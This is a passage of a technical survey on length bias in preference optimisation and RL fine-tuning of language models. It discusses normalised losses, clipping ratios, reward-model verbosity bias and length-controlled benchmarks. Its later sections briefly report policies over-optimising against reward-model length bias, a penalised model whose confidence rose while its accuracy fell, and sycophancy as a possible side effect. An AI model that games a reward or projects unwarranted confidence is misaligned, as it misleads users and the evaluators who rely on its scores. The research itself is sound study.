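Losing this guarantee may be acceptable, since no trained policy reaches the exact optimum. But β then no longer has its usual interpretation, and only experiments can show how far the policy will move from the reference model.

### REFA and the shortening of rejected answers

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that normalisation replaces one length bias with another. They start from the conjecture that, for some set of coherent answers, the average surprise per token falls as length increases. They call this the Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion (URSLA). A plot of UltraFeedback answers shows this decline for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

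Their lemma combines this conjecture with the loss. Write S(y) for a rejected answer's average surprise and |y| for its length. A normalised loss falls when S(y) rises, and by the conjecture S(y) rises when |y| falls. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂|y| = (∂loss/∂S) · (∂S/∂|y|) > 0

because both factors are negative. Gupta and colleagues conclude that training can lower the loss by cutting rejected answers short, without learning what is wrong with them.

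The calculation is correct, but training cannot take the step it describes, because the rejected answers are fixed texts whose length does not depend on the model's parameters. Training can change only the probability of each token in them. It lowers the probability of every token in a rejected answer, including the end-of-sequence token, so the model becomes *less* likely to stop where that answer stopped. Lowering the probability of an ordinary token in mid-sentence frees probability for all the alternatives, including stopping, but stopping usually starts with a tiny probability there and would gain little.

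Dividing by length affects stopping more directly by changing the weight of each token. Each token in a 20-token answer has a weight of β/20, ten times as much as in a 200-token answer. Training therefore strongly discourages stopping early when the short answer is rejected, and strongly encourages it when the short answer is preferred. The net effect depends on the labels, and the loss itself does not favour shorter answers in general.

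REFA's remedy is a penalty on stopping early:

penalty = λ Σ P(end-of-sequence token at |y|) · max(0, target − |y|)

The sum covers all the answers to a prompt, and the target is the length of the longest. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, the longest has 300, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to ending the shorter answer where it does. With λ = 0.00005, the shorter answer's penalty is 0.00005 × 0.8 × 250 = 0.01. Because the sum includes preferred answers, the penalty discourages stopping at the end of a good short answer as much as at the end of a bad one, so it works as a general length bonus.

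In the experiments on the base version of Mistral 7B, a larger λ gave longer answers, and a moderate value of 0.00005 gave the best win rates. A length bonus would have these effects whether or not the URSLA shortcut exists. Gupta and colleagues do not report measuring whether a normalised loss makes models cut off poor answers. They describe SimPO's outputs as terse compared with REFA's, but REFA's penalty lengthens outputs, so the comparison cannot show whether normalisation has this effect.

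REFA scored higher than SimPO overall. Its main version had a length-controlled win rate of 22.8% on the Mistral base model, compared with 21.5% for SimPO, and 25.6% on the Llama-3 base model, compared with 22.0%. These gains do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because REFA also learns from sets of more than two answers at once, and Gupta and colleagues took SimPO's scores from the original SimPO paper. In the tests on instruction-tuned models, different reward models also labelled the two methods' data.

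Two variants give better evidence for targeting the end-of-sequence token. One rewards the model for giving that token a high probability where an answer ends, and it made outputs shorter as λ grew. The other sets a budget of b tokens, penalising the average probability of stopping before b and rewarding the average probability of stopping after it. With budgets from 128 to 512 tokens, average length moved towards the budget as λ increased, though strict enforcement lowered the win rate. Developers can therefore control length directly instead of through a likelihood term.

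### Keeping up the likelihood of training answers

Another family of terms deals with a side effect of preference training, the tendency of both answers in a pair to become less probable. The usual remedy adds a reward for the preferred answer's likelihood, as in supervised fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues' survey of losses shows that methods differ on whether to divide it by length. RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO add −λ log π(y_w | x), the sum over tokens. ORPO adds the average. (RRHF even mixes the two, since it ranks answers by their averages and then adds a summed term.)

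Minimising the summed term is ordinary maximum-likelihood training, and the best-fitting model reproduces the lengths in the data. The term is larger for long answers, but this does not make the model favour short ones, because the preferred answers are fixed and training can reduce the term only by making them more probable.

The average is the version that creates a bias. Suppose half of the preferred answers have 20 tokens, half have 200, and the two kinds are identical until the short ones stop. At that point, each short answer gives stopping a weight of 1/20, and each long answer gives continuing a weight of 1/200. The model that minimises the average therefore stops with probability

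(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/200) = 10/11

or 91% of the time, instead of 50%. Dividing by length has turned a neutral term into a strong preference for short answers. In a full preference loss, other terms would work against this, and a small λ would limit the effect.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which keeps the combined likelihood of the two answers close to its starting value. In the paper's example, a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training on the first two lowers both. The probability they lose goes to the third answer, which was never in the data.

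Their regulariser uses the typical token probability of an answer, written p̄(y) here, which is the exponential of its average log-likelihood:

penalty = λ ( log [ (p̄(y_w) + p̄(y_l)) / (p̄_ref(y_w) + p̄_ref(y_l)) ] )²

With raw probabilities, this term would depend almost entirely on the shorter answer. For answers of 20 and 200 tokens at 0.5 nats per token, the total would be e^−10 + e^−100, and the long answer would contribute nothing measurable. The penalty would in effect hold the short answer's probability fixed, even if that answer were the rejected one. After length normalisation, each answer contributes e^−0.5, or about 0.61. If training lowers the rejected answer's value to 0.50, the preferred answer's has to rise to about 0.71 to keep the total unchanged.

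So normalisation removes a real distortion here, but the original justification for the penalty no longer holds. The two normalised values add up to 1.21, which cannot be a share of the model's total probability. The three-answer illustration also does not carry over to real texts. A pair with a combined probability of e^−10 holds about 0.005% of the total, so even reducing it to zero would barely raise the combined probability of all other answers. The penalty is better seen as a limit on how far the model's average confidence in the training answers can drift.

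#### A few tokens account for most of the fall

Im and colleagues also examined which tokens lose likelihood. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens had a log-ratio between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in an answer was typically around −10. Based on a rough calculation from the figures for two other models, tokens with a log-ratio below −2 accounted for about two thirds of the net fall in log-likelihood, although they made up only 4.9% of tokens for Mistral and 1.8% for OLMo.

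The choice between sums and averages matters here because a single token with a log-ratio of −10 lowers the summed log-ratio of a 200-token answer by 10 nats, but the average by only 0.05. Such large shifts on single tokens also suggest that the earlier picture of small, uniform shifts per token is too simple for DPO.

The end-of-text token accounts for 37 of the 1,016 outliers in OLMo, or 3.6%, although an answer of a few hundred tokens contains it only once. DPO could lengthen outputs by sharply reducing the probability of stopping. Im and colleagues do not investigate this or report output lengths, so the link is a guess.

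They say that low-probability tokens dominate the regulariser's gradient because it is inversely proportional to a token's probability, and they use this to explain the regulariser's effect. Like Liu and colleagues' argument about DPO, this greatly overstates the effect of low probability. A very rare token has about 20 times the influence of one with a probability of 0.95 when each is measured through its own logit, not the ten million times in their example.

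The effect on outliers also varied by model. The regularised method, N-DPO, moved the lowest log-ratios in each answer closer to zero in Llama but further from zero in Mistral. In Mistral, the average outlier fell from −4.1 under DPO to −6.0 under N-DPO, and the most extreme fell from −22.6 to −40.3. This may be because the learning rate chosen for N-DPO on that model was three times DPO's.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.7% with DPO to 25.5% with N-DPO for Mistral, from 21.7% to 25.0% for Llama and from 9.0% to 9.9% for OLMo. The Llama gain is a relative increase of 15%, not the "more than 20%" in the paper's abstract. N-DPO both divides DPO's log-ratios by length and adds the penalty. A separate comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, which was a gain of 0.7 to 1.9 points over length-normalised DPO. N-DPO also preserved general abilities better than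 DPO. Average scores on seven benchmarks changed by −1.0, +3.0 and +0.7 points relative to the starting models, compared with −2.8, −3.3 and −1.6 for DPO.

### The same dispute in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning disagree about length normalisation too, but over a different ratio. The software generates a batch of answers with the current policy and then updates the policy several times on that batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each answer by the importance ratio

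w = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

The ratio w compares the current policy with the policy that generated the batch a few updates ago, not with the reference model. It therefore does not measure how far training has moved the model overall, and a method may use it with or without a separate KL penalty. Like DPO's log-ratio, it starts out neutral, since w = 1 for every answer before the first update. The length problem arises because small changes accumulate across tokens. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.001 nats, w is 1.1 for a 100-token answer and 7.4 for a 2,000-token one.

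PPO and GRPO avoid such large values by using a separate ratio for each token and clipping it, which means ignoring any incentive to move it beyond a set range. In 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba proposed a ratio for the whole answer in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), on the grounds that the reward also belongs to the whole answer. GSPO takes the |y|-th root:

s = w^(1/|y|)

In the example, s is 1.001 for both answers. The Qwen team divided by length to reduce the variance of the ratio and to use one clipping range for answers of all lengths. That range was very narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004.

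*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025), which introduces the FSPO method, argues that no single clipping range is fair to all lengths. If token log-ratios vary independently, the spread of their sum grows with the square root of length, and the spread of their average shrinks by the same factor. FSPO therefore clips the summed log-ratio to a band whose width grows with √|y|. The table shows how often three rules would clip an answer at the upper limit, assuming independent token log-ratios with a mean of zero and an invented standard deviation of 0.01.

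| Upper limit | 100 tokens | 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1.2 | 3% | 36% |
| s = 1.0004 | 34% | 2% |
| log w = 0.015 × √(number of tokens) | 7% | 7% |

A fixed limit on the whole ratio mostly clips long answers, and a fixed limit on the normalised ratio mostly clips short ones. The square-root band clips both at the same rate in the table, but only under the assumption that token log-ratios are independent. If an update shifts them all in the same direction, their sum grows in proportion to length and GSPO's fixed range is fairer. In the FSPO paper's experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, FSPO made clipping rates more even across lengths.

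*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (LUSPO, 2026) deals with the gradient instead. Taking the root also divides each answer's gradient by its length, so each token in a correct 200-token solution gets five times as strong a push as each token in a correct 1,000-token one. Long wrong answers likewise get a weaker push per token, as with PPO's averaged loss. According to the paper, GSPO can make response lengths collapse. LUSPO multiplies each answer's loss by its number of tokens, which restores equal weight per token, and still uses s for clipping.

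*VESPO* (2026) keeps the unnormalised ratio w and passes it through a smooth function that damps extreme values. Importance ratios are meant to make averages over old samples match what the new policy would produce, and only w does this. When w is 7.4, the new policy generates the answer 7.4 times as often as the old one did, but s is only 1.001, so weighting by s barely accounts for the change. The paper reports stable training on mathematical problems even when the samples were far out of date.

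VESPO's objection is statistically sound, but the effect of damping also depends on length. Under the assumptions in the table, the standard deviation of log w is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 0.5 for a 2,500-token one, so a function that shrinks extreme values of w will affect long answers more often.

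## How can one tell whether a regulariser is acting as a length penalty?

The most direct test is to replace the regulariser with a plain length penalty, tuned to give the same average output length, and see whether the outputs are just as good. If they are, the reference model's probabilities were correcting length and had little other effect.

Reward models and AI judges often give longer outputs higher scores, while a penalty on low reference likelihood favours short outputs. The penalty can therefore raise the gold reward simply by offsetting the reward model's verbosity bias, and this correction is easy to mistake for successful regularisation.

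### How two biases cancel

Suppose a reward model measures quality accurately but adds 0.001 for every token. The table gives invented values for four answers to one prompt. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 per token, so its column also shows each answer's true quality. The likelihood penalty adds 0.002 times the sequence log-likelihood, which is negative.

| Answer | Tokens | Sequence log-likelihood | Proxy reward | With length penalty | With likelihood penalty |
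|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −23 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.454 |
| B | 100 | −48 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.524 |
| C | 180 | −95 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.470 |
| D | 300 | −146 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.418 |

Without a penalty, best-of-N returns D, the worst of the four answers. With either penalty it returns B, the best, and both penalties rank all four answers in the same order. The likelihood penalty raised true quality from 0.41 to 0.52 because each extra token lowers the log-likelihood by about half a nat. Multiplied by β, that is a deduction of about 0.001 per token, the same size as the reward model's bonus. Someone who saw only the rise in quality might instead credit the penalty with preventing over-optimisation.

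If the reward model adds v per token and the log-likelihood falls by h nats per token, the two biases cancel when β = v/h. A developer who tunes β on gold reward could end up with this value even if staying close to the reference model had no other benefit.

### Do reward models still favour long answers?

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had ten common reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Part of this preference comes from the people who label the data. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that an AI annotator told to prefer longer answers matches 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous models.

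Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a bias against long answers in several newer reward models. For school-level maths problems, they collected wrong answers averaging 184 words and correct ones averaging 171, and had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the ordinary answers, but scored the correct ones higher at a high rate once they were expanded. Several newer models did worse on the expanded versions, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove verbosity bias, and may have overcorrected.

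If a reward model penalises verbosity, a likelihood penalty would add to the bias against long answers. But a reward model's length preference can change direction with the task. When Lamparth and colleagues had the same five models score answers to AlpacaEval's general instructions, four slightly favoured longer answers, with average within-prompt correlations between 0.065 and 0.168, and one slightly favoured shorter answers (−0.061). Researchers therefore need to measure a reward model's length preference on the kind of prompt they plan to use.

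### Split the likelihood into length and the rest

For each prompt, fit a straight line to the candidates' log-likelihoods against their lengths. This splits the regulariser into two parts:

β log π_ref(y | x) = β(a − h|y|) + β e(y)

The fitted line gives a and h, and the residual e(y) is how much more or less probable the answer is than its length predicts. One can then run the selection with the length part alone and with the residual alone. If the length part produces the whole gain in gold reward, the regulariser is acting as a length penalty. If the residual also raises the gold reward, the reference model is contributing something else, such as a penalty on garbled text.

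In the example, the slope is −0.48 nats per token and no residual exceeds 5 nats, or 0.01 after multiplying by β. Adding the residuals alone to the proxy rewards leaves D in first place. For a KL penalty during training, one splits the log-ratio on outputs that the policy generates.

Fitting one line to all prompts together can give a misleading result, as Lamparth and colleagues showed for corrections to reward models. They generated 64 answers per prompt with a small Llama model and tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 (absolute values, averaged over the five reward models). Three of the reward models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter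 ones higher. The correction had therefore made matters worse for best-of-N. This can happen when reward rises more steeply with length across prompts than among answers to the same prompt, so that subtracting the pooled curve removes too much.

### Match the average length

One can compare the regulariser with a plain length penalty by fixing β, recording the average output length, and adjusting λ in R(x, y) − λ|y| until the average length is the same. If the likelihood penalty then gives a higher gold reward, the reference model's probabilities help beyond their effect on length. If it gives a lower one, they do harm, perhaps by favouring bland, predictable text. It also helps to check how often the two rules choose the same answer, because one may shorten every answer a little while the other shortens a few drastically.

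Singhal and colleagues ran a similar control for reward models. Training with their target-length formula gave win rates over the fine-tuned model of 56% on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with real reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%. On this measure, the learned rewards did little better than a length target, although the simulated judges may be biased towards length.

A length penalty used as a control may change more than length, as training on length alone evidently did in the same experiment. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the fine-tuned model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's averaged 118.

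### Compare outputs of similar length

Another way to remove the effect of length is to sort the outputs into bands by length. Singhal and colleagues used bands 20 tokens wide, calculated how much PPO raised the average reward within each band, and averaged these gains, weighting each band by its number of outputs. The rest of the total gain comes from outputs moving into longer bands, where rewards are higher.

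| Training | Total reward gain | Gain within bands | Share within bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, β = 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| WebGPT, β = 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 15.1% |
| Stack, β = 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, β = 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| RLCD, β = 0.12 | 0.61 | about 0.12 | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty coefficient β reduced the total reward gain by 0.62 but left the gain within length bands almost unchanged, so nearly all the reward it removed had come from increased length. On RLCD, the stronger penalty also roughly halved the gain within length bands, so it held back improvements unrelated to length.

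These figures use the proxy reward, but a test of a regulariser should use the gold reward. Comparing outputs within length bands also works only where the two sets of outputs overlap in length. On WebGPT and Stack, the outputs before and after standard PPO hardly overlapped, so Singhal and colleagues added the runs with a larger β. If a band mixes prompts, a long answer to an easy question may be compared with a typical answer to a hard one.

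### Vary β and plot length too

As β rises from zero in the four-answer example, best-of-N first returns D (300 tokens, true quality 0.41), then B (100 tokens, 0.52) once β passes about 0.0009, and then A (40 tokens, 0.46) above 0.0048. A regulariser that first curbed over-optimisation and then became too strict would produce the same rise and fall in quality.

Plotting gold reward against average length, with one curve for different values of β and another for different values of λ, helps to show whether the likelihood penalty works only by controlling length. If the curves coincide, the likelihood penalty does nothing that a length penalty could not. If the likelihood penalty's curve is higher at the same length, it improves reward in some way beyond controlling length.

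At the largest values of β, a KL penalty in training should bring the average length back to the reference model's, but a penalty on the improbability of each selected output keeps pushing towards the shortest candidates.

### Can a judge be corrected for length?

All of these comparisons need a gold reward model or a judge, and if it favours long outputs, it will make harmless shortening look harmful. The usual remedy is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences between a model's answers and a baseline's:

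P(model's answer preferred) = σ( m + φ tanh(Δ/s) + g_x )

Here m is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The term g_x accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh makes very large length differences count only a little more than moderate ones. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

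The length correction makes the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

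Length control does not remove the influence of length altogether. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits and then ran AlpacaEval with limits of varying strictness. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the length-controlled win rate in this experiment moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Some of the movement may be deserved, since a tight limit can make an answer worse as well as shorter. But this six-point range is larger than the gains over DPO given earlier for SamPO, N-DPO and, on Llama3-8B-Instruct, LD-DPO, which were all below four points. Differences in length could account for part of these gains, even though the win rates were length-controlled.

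*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's length correction can fail because its regression reliably estimates the effect of length only if a model writes both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval does not check. A regulariser that makes nearly all outputs short could therefore weaken the correction that researchers use to evaluate it.

### Matching lengths before judging

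Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths before the judge sees the answers. They assume that quality is the sum of desirability (properties such as correctness and consistency) and information mass (the amount of information in the answer). Length matters in this account because longer answers usually contain more information. When GPT-4 compared answers with versions that repeated the same text three times, the repeated versions won less than half the time. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

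The AdapAlpaca benchmark has five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compares each answer with a reference in the same length band. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three prompts. The "quality" prompt asks for relevant, logical and detailed answers.

| GPT-4's prompt | Humans, standard reference | Length-controlled | Humans, matched reference | GPT-4 as judge, matched reference |
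|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rates with the votes of humans judging answers against the standard reference, and find gaps of 7 to 24 points. These gaps overstate the error, because the votes include the humans' own preference for longer answers, which the length-controlled rate is meant to exclude. Compared with human votes on length-matched answers, the gaps are about 6, 2 and 10 points, still larger than AdapAlpaca's gaps of about 1 point.

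Length matching also shows how much of DPO's benefit depends on length. For three sizes of the Tulu 2 model, DPO raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points and made answers 39% to 45% longer. With length-matched references, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so between a sixth and a third of the improvement disappeared. But the length bands are wide, and GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers.

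### What else changes when outputs get shorter

A length correction can have large side effects. In a GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the strongest length penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels. A researcher who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem.

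Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to optimisation shifting from one bias to another. Reward models tend to penalise hedged answers, and hedging takes words, so a length penalty further favours answers that sound certain. They did not directly test whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's bias towards confidence, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. The estimate of the fall in accuracy is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52% for the penalised runs, and part of the fall could be damage from a strong penalty.

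Sycophancy is also worth tracking. Among 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Lamparth and colleagues found this association after allowing for differences between models and prompts. It does not show that shortening answers makes models more sycophantic, but it is a reason to check for that side effect. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on outputs from best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different reference models, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

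### What counts as a neutral length?

A regulariser that shortens outputs is not necessarily at fault, and neither is a reward model that favours longer ones, because extra words can contain information the reader needs. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. This drop does not prove that the model lost information about quality, because the labels used to measure accuracy may have the same length bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite stronger evidence from another study, in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

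One suggested test is to apply a fraction of a correction and increase it step by step. If some fraction improves true quality but the full correction lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If every fraction lowers quality, the correction is removing something useful.

The test still needs a definition of quality, and researchers choose different ones. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model's answers would win if they were as long as the baseline's, while a KL penalty pulls lengths towards the reference model's. Fein and colleagues want rewards to be independent of length among equally correct answers, but not in general. This definition suits maths problems better than requests for advice.

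*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that most prompts have no correct length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. The paper proposes putting a word limit in the prompt and counting any answer that exceeds it as a loss. For training, the researchers add limits to existing preference pairs and reverse the label when the preferred answer exceeds the limit and the other does not.

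On prompts with word limits, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time. R-DPO, which corrects for length in the loss, reduced this to 45.0% at its stronger setting, and training on the pairs with word limits reduced it to 7.1%. With the limits cut to a tenth, the R-DPO model exceeded them nearly every time, because it had learned to write shorter answers in general but not to adjust their length to the request.
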